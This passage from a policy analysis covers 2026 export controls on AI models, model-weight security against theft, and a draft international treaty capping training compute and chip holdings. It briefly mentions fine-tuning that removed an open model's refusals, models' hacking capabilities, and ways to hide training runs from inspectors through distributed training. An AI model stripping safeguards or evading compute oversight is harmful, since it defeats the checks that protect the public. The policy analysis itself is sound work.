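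Rozenshtein considers another basis for the order, which is that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building attack software, might themselves be controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards could reliably block such answers, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the customer who sued had employees in Canada and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The firm adds that if Commerce does have this authority, it could apply it to a wide range of cloud services.

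In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that tried to control the export of model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it required a licence to export closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted open weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. It would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers, and according to Kaplan, most Claude models from 2026 would have fallen below its threshold.

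### Where export controls can still work

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage where a government can block something that users or developers can't easily get elsewhere.

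The think tank FDD (2025) names several possible targets for controls, including chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and the knowledge of how to build models. Controls on these can delay the training of the next model, though they delay it less for developers that need few chips, such as Z.ai.

Governments can also restrict developers. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the United States seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. The Chinese restrictions could have more effect, because only Beijing can forbid a Chinese company to publish its weights.

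Some control over rented computing remains after a model's weights are published. The International Center for Law & Economics points to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools as the places where people use AI. A US ban on downloading foreign weights would be less effective. An article in Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that copies spread within minutes and that only legitimate American users would obey, though the article argues that governments should find some way to restrict dangerous open models.

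Earlier controls on software give little reason for confidence. In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. By 1996 it no longer classed most commercial encryption as a munition, though export controls remained. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) concludes that controls on digital goods have fared far worse than those on physical goods.

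Cody accepts that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have slowed China. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls. That doesn't show whether the controls slowed China, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

### Protecting the weights from theft

The usual starting point for weight security is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation identified 38 ways to steal a model. They defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

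| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | the leading state hacking organisations, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | the same organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends that a company keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let very few people read them, plan for dishonest employees, and use chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs. The report judged that SL5, its highest security level, was out of reach in 2024 and would take years of work and government help.

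A company can slow the theft of model weights by limiting its servers' outgoing traffic, because weights are much larger than the text the servers normally send. At about four bytes per token, a group of servers writing 10,000 tokens per second for customers sends 0.32 megabits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second wouldn't disturb users. At that limit, sending GLM-5.2's 755 GB file would take 70 days, compared with under two hours at a gigabit per second. The limit doesn't help against an employee who can carry out a storage drive, or a hacker who can switch it off.

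In May 2025, Anthropic adopted limits of this kind and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It designed these protections mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups, not the most capable states. It is unclear how far Anthropic and other laboratories have progressed since then, because a detailed public account would also help thieves.

Nationality rules are a crude way to reduce theft by insiders. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix a model's safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, though citizens and permanent residents among them would keep their access.

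### Whether the restriction achieved anything

Critics of the order point to the models that remained available. Cody argues that the order did little for security because GPT-5.5 had broadly the same hacking ability. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, although Mythos Preview succeeded more often. Four days after the order, anyone could also download GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that people in Silicon Valley praised it for matching Opus 4.8 at agent work.

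CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Many programmers could manage with a model at that level, but an attacker would have lost more by switching, because GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the UK's network attack test and never succeeded in Anthropic's test of taking control of programs. GPT-5.5 was the closer substitute for hacking, but it was a hosted model, so the government could have restricted it too.

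Graylin and Rosenwasser also think the order damaged trust in American providers and pushed customers towards open models. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably came before June, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the order.

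The argument for delay is that even a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems first, as Project Glasswing's partners could during their four-month head start with Mythos Preview. The June order gave defenders no head start, and it cut Glasswing partners off from Mythos 5 for two weeks, some for longer. Axios reports that it also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. The argument for delay therefore supports selective access, as in the 26 June letter, much better than a general shutdown.

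A simple calculation shows why the length of a head start matters. Assume that defenders know all the flaws at the beginning and repair a constant proportion of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. If d is the head start and h the time they take to repair half the systems, then

share still vulnerable = 0.5^(d ÷ h).

| Head start | Half repaired in one month | Half repaired in six months |
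|---|---|---|
| 19 days, the length of the shutdown | 65% | 93% |
| 4 months | 6% | 63% |
| 7 months | 1% | 45% |

Four months is enough to protect nearly everyone if developers fix flaws quickly and users install the updates promptly. Otherwise, most systems will still be vulnerable when attackers catch up, and the published fixes may even show attackers where to look. The number of flaws discovered doesn't show which of these happened. Glasswing's partners would also have to report when developers fixed each flaw and how many users had installed the update by the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

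How much the head start protected also depends on whether attackers would find the same flaws as Glasswing's partners. Researchers could test this by giving GLM-5.3 old versions of the programs the partners had examined. The partners' repairs would block many attacks if the model mostly found flaws they had already reported, but far fewer if it mostly found others.

The most useful evidence on the June order would be what people who had tried to misuse Fable 5 did during the 19 days. OpenAI could look for similar requests to GPT-5.5 and check whether its safeguards stopped them. The order achieved little if most of these people continued with GPT-5.5, but it delayed misuse somewhat if they gave up or did noticeably worse. Nobody has comparable records for people who downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it themselves.

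## A proposed treaty that limits chips as well as training runs

A draft treaty from November 2025 would limit how many chips anyone can keep without supervision. This goes further than an order to one provider, which affects only the copies on that provider's servers, or a compute threshold, which affects only developers with large training runs. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. MIRI wants this because, according to its *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods.

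*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues warn that if training keeps getting more efficient, home computers will eventually become dangerous. Governments might be unable to monitor those computers, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. The treaty is meant to stop AI development before that point.

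### The limits and the reasons for them

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its members would accept these rules:

| Subject | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | banned above 10^24 FLOP, approval needed above 10^22 | stops large clusters from producing more capable models |
| Further training of existing models | banned above 10^23 FLOP | stops large improvements to weights that people already have |
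| Chips | more computing power or memory than 16 H100s only in declared, monitored facilities | keeps hidden hardware below the minimum for a banned training run |
| Research | bans or monitoring for more efficient training, training across many sites, and better AI chips | keeps the minimum training hardware from falling |
| Running existing models | allowed, with inspections at large facilities | preserves the benefits of current AI |

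The limits on training and chips depend on each other. Inspectors can't observe a training run on hardware they don't know about, so the cap on training works only if hidden hardware is too slow to exceed it.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is low. GLM-5.2's pre-training took nearly seven times that amount, and even Muse Glimmer, which runs on a gaming card, took about two and a half times the cap. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore set the cap slightly below the leading models of August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

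For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit all its code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

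### What 16 chips could train and run

The time a group of 16 chips needs to reach each cap is

FLOP ÷ (16 × useful operations per second per chip).

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the H100's top speed, or about 10^15 useful operations per second. The rate assumed in earlier sections, 4 × 10^14, gives longer times.

| Cap | At Scher and colleagues' rate | At the earlier rate |
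|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, approval needed | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, limit for existing models | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP, limit for new models | 2 years | 5 years |

Sixteen chips are therefore a weak barrier to unapproved medium-sized runs, but a strong one to a single run at the main cap.

The treaty would still allow modifications that take little compute. Anthropic used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, less than a third of the amount that requires approval, and 16 chips could do the same work in under six days. Adding a skill may take more compute than the treaty allows. In OpenAI's study, the attacker with $1 million for chips would use seven times the limit for existing models and need more than three years on 16 chips.

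The limit also determines which models people could run in private. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory.

| Model | Memory needed | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, compressed | under 32 GB | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | under 80 GB | yes |
| GLM-5.3, 4-bit | 558 GB | yes |
| GLM-5.3, 8-bit | 893 GB | yes |
| Muse Spark Open, 8-bit | 816 GB, plus working space | yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4-bit | 1,500 GB, plus working space | no |

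An eight-chip H200 server, the usual machine for GLM-5.3, is below both the memory and computing power limits. Scher and colleagues say the coalition might later have to lower the limit to eight H100s. If the memory limit fell in proportion, to 640 GB, owners would have to register a server that holds the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3, but the 4-bit version would still fit on unregistered hardware.

The chip limit has more effect on work that needs many copies of a model. Sixteen H100s could hold the 8-bit GLM-5.3 and about 110 agents, each with 100,000 tokens of text. Ten thousand such agents, the number OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, would need about 1,450 H100s, so they would have to run in a declared facility.

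### Models that are already public

Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty couldn't stop people from using weights that developers have already published. They say governments therefore need to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control the use of models as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

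In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Models that meet this standard can still be harmful. If the treaty took effect now, a criminal could still write exploits with GLM-5.3 on an unregistered server.

The treaty would also help defenders by delaying the release of better attack models. If defenders repair half of the vulnerable systems every six months, as in the earlier calculation, a four-month head start leaves 63 per cent vulnerable, but three years without a more capable open-weight model would leave under 2 per cent. New software would bring new flaws, so the real figure would be higher.

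Old models can also improve without further training, as GLM-5.3 did when Japan's AI Safety Institute changed its test settings. The draft doesn't count prompting as training, though the technical body would look for new prompting methods that make old models more capable.

The draft treaty's definition of a training run doesn't settle whether inspectors should count each update to a model that learns in use separately or add the updates together. By the earlier estimate, one update to Cursor's Composer takes up to 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the level that requires approval, but nine days of updates of that size would total 10^23 FLOP.

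### Training over the internet

The chip limit is based on the assumption that a large training run needs many chips in one place. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every batch of text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), one exchange over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would take eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

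A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches. The sites then combine their changes and start again from the result. They can also send the changes with fewer bits per number, or send only the most important changes.

The US company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens with 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The sites worked separately for about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging results. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes a larger run, Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. In 2026 another project completed Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Its training used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times INTELLECT-1's compute and about half the treaty's main cap.

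These runs didn't use home computers. Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips or the equivalent. Eight B200s have more computing power and memory than 16 H100s, so every contributor would have had to register under the treaty. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil says that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible, although it might be possible across several small data centres.

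The method also loses efficiency as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Extending the trend suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same performance.

Post-training is easier to spread out because most of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model to produce attempts. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. The company trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster. The lower cap on further training is important because post-training is easier to spread out and because it gave GLM-5.3 its hacking skill.

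Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet-based training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 but was still a thousandth of that used in the largest conventional runs. It doubts that internet-based runs will catch up this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) reports that the volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Epoch AI estimates that this much computing power could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That would be far less than the largest models use in training, but 20 times the treaty's cap.

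*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tests the treaty's chip limit by simulating a well-funded developer that divides its chips among sites below the limit and connects them over the internet. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, found that the developer could exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap. The draft already treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors might not discover it. At 10^26 FLOP, the hardware would cost billions of dollars. The results for the largest training runs are uncertain because Rahman extrapolates from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model.

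Rahman considers limits on internet speed impractical and traffic monitoring too easy to evade. He recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a limit on memory as well as computing power. Using more sites also requires more purchases and more staff, and any staff member could report the project. Scher and colleagues have added the memory limit to their draft. Rahman estimates that this limit would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 FLOP by about half.

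Large companies may also spread one run over several huge data centres because no single site has enough electricity, a possibility that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines. This is less of a problem for the treaty, since each site would still be easy to find.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding the chips isn't enough to enforce the treaty, because it allows a data centre to run old models but not to train a large new one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor chips, verify what their owners report or enforce limits.

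Some monitoring methods already work. Cloud companies record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and power meters can reveal a large cluster. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

The treaty would benefit most from a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip that records its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature.

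Under the draft treaty, inspectors would work inside the data centres from the start, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They could ask an operator to declare what its chips had computed, then rerun part of the work to check. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors couldn't verify.

Inspectors could also require slow cables between groups of chips, because ordinary training needs far more communication than running a model does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that training methods like DiLoCo, which are designed for slow connections, weaken this safeguard.

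Ansari argues that the equipment only has to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. That standard is realistic for declared facilities, where people can investigate a broken seal, but it doesn't help with chips that inspectors have never found.

### Enforcement

Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Sixteen H100s draw only about 20 kilowatts, so satellites and electricity records would be unlikely to reveal them. Authorities would have to rely on sales records, informants and compulsory reporting. Smuggling makes this harder, and Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably entered China illegally.

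The draft treaty's timetable has a gap. Article V requires countries to locate and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. According to the draft's figures, a cluster of 100 chips could reach the main cap in 117 days.

Scher and colleagues reply that no single measure has to catch everyone. Countries would combine their own intelligence with reports from whistleblowers, who could receive asylum, and up to 20 short-notice inspections per country each year. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the treaty would permit members to sabotage or bomb a project aimed at superintelligence. The threat of an attack might deter a government, but an attack based on mistaken intelligence could start a war. A country that left the treaty would have to give up its large clusters or disable them. The commentary acknowledges that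 North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### Costs for ordinary users and researchers

Few individuals would have to register anything, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing chatbots, and owners of small clusters could move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

Organisations would notice the limit sooner. The draft's example of a cluster that needs monitoring is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each, and many universities and companies have that much equipment. The treaty would restrict open research more. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens in August 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*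 (2026). By the 6 × N × D formula, this takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the cap. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run needs 11 large Nvidia systems for about three months. The project publishes its code, data and failed experiments, so the treaty would stop some of the research that outsiders can inspect most closely.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry. They consider these sacrifices justified because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower could reasonably accept a cap on the largest runs and reject the rest of the treaty.

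### Better algorithms

The treaty's limits would lose their effect if researchers kept making training more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, to remain as strict, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after the second and less than one after the third.

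They chose the 10^24 cap with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10^24 in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. On their own assumptions, the safety margin is already gone. The technical body could lower the cap, but then an even larger share of ordinary research would need permission.

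Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computing alone would fail. The restrictions could slow progress that depends on large experiments, because those need registered chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions would work less well against a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers. The restrictions also could not remove methods that researchers have already published, such as DiLoCo.

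### Concentration of power

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council. Either could block the technical body's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty for every member. Their inspectors would approve other countries' training runs, and governments would monitor AI researchers.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and they propose keeping them legally narrow and adding transparency rules. They also argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with little public oversight. That argument supports the treaty only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect in the coming years. Otherwise, the new surveillance would do certain harm to guard against a remote danger. Even if the danger is near, countries outside the council have good reason to demand a vote on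 amendments.

In the conference version of July 2026, Scher and colleagues still say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chip sales, sharing the locations of large data centres and notifying other governments of major training runs.
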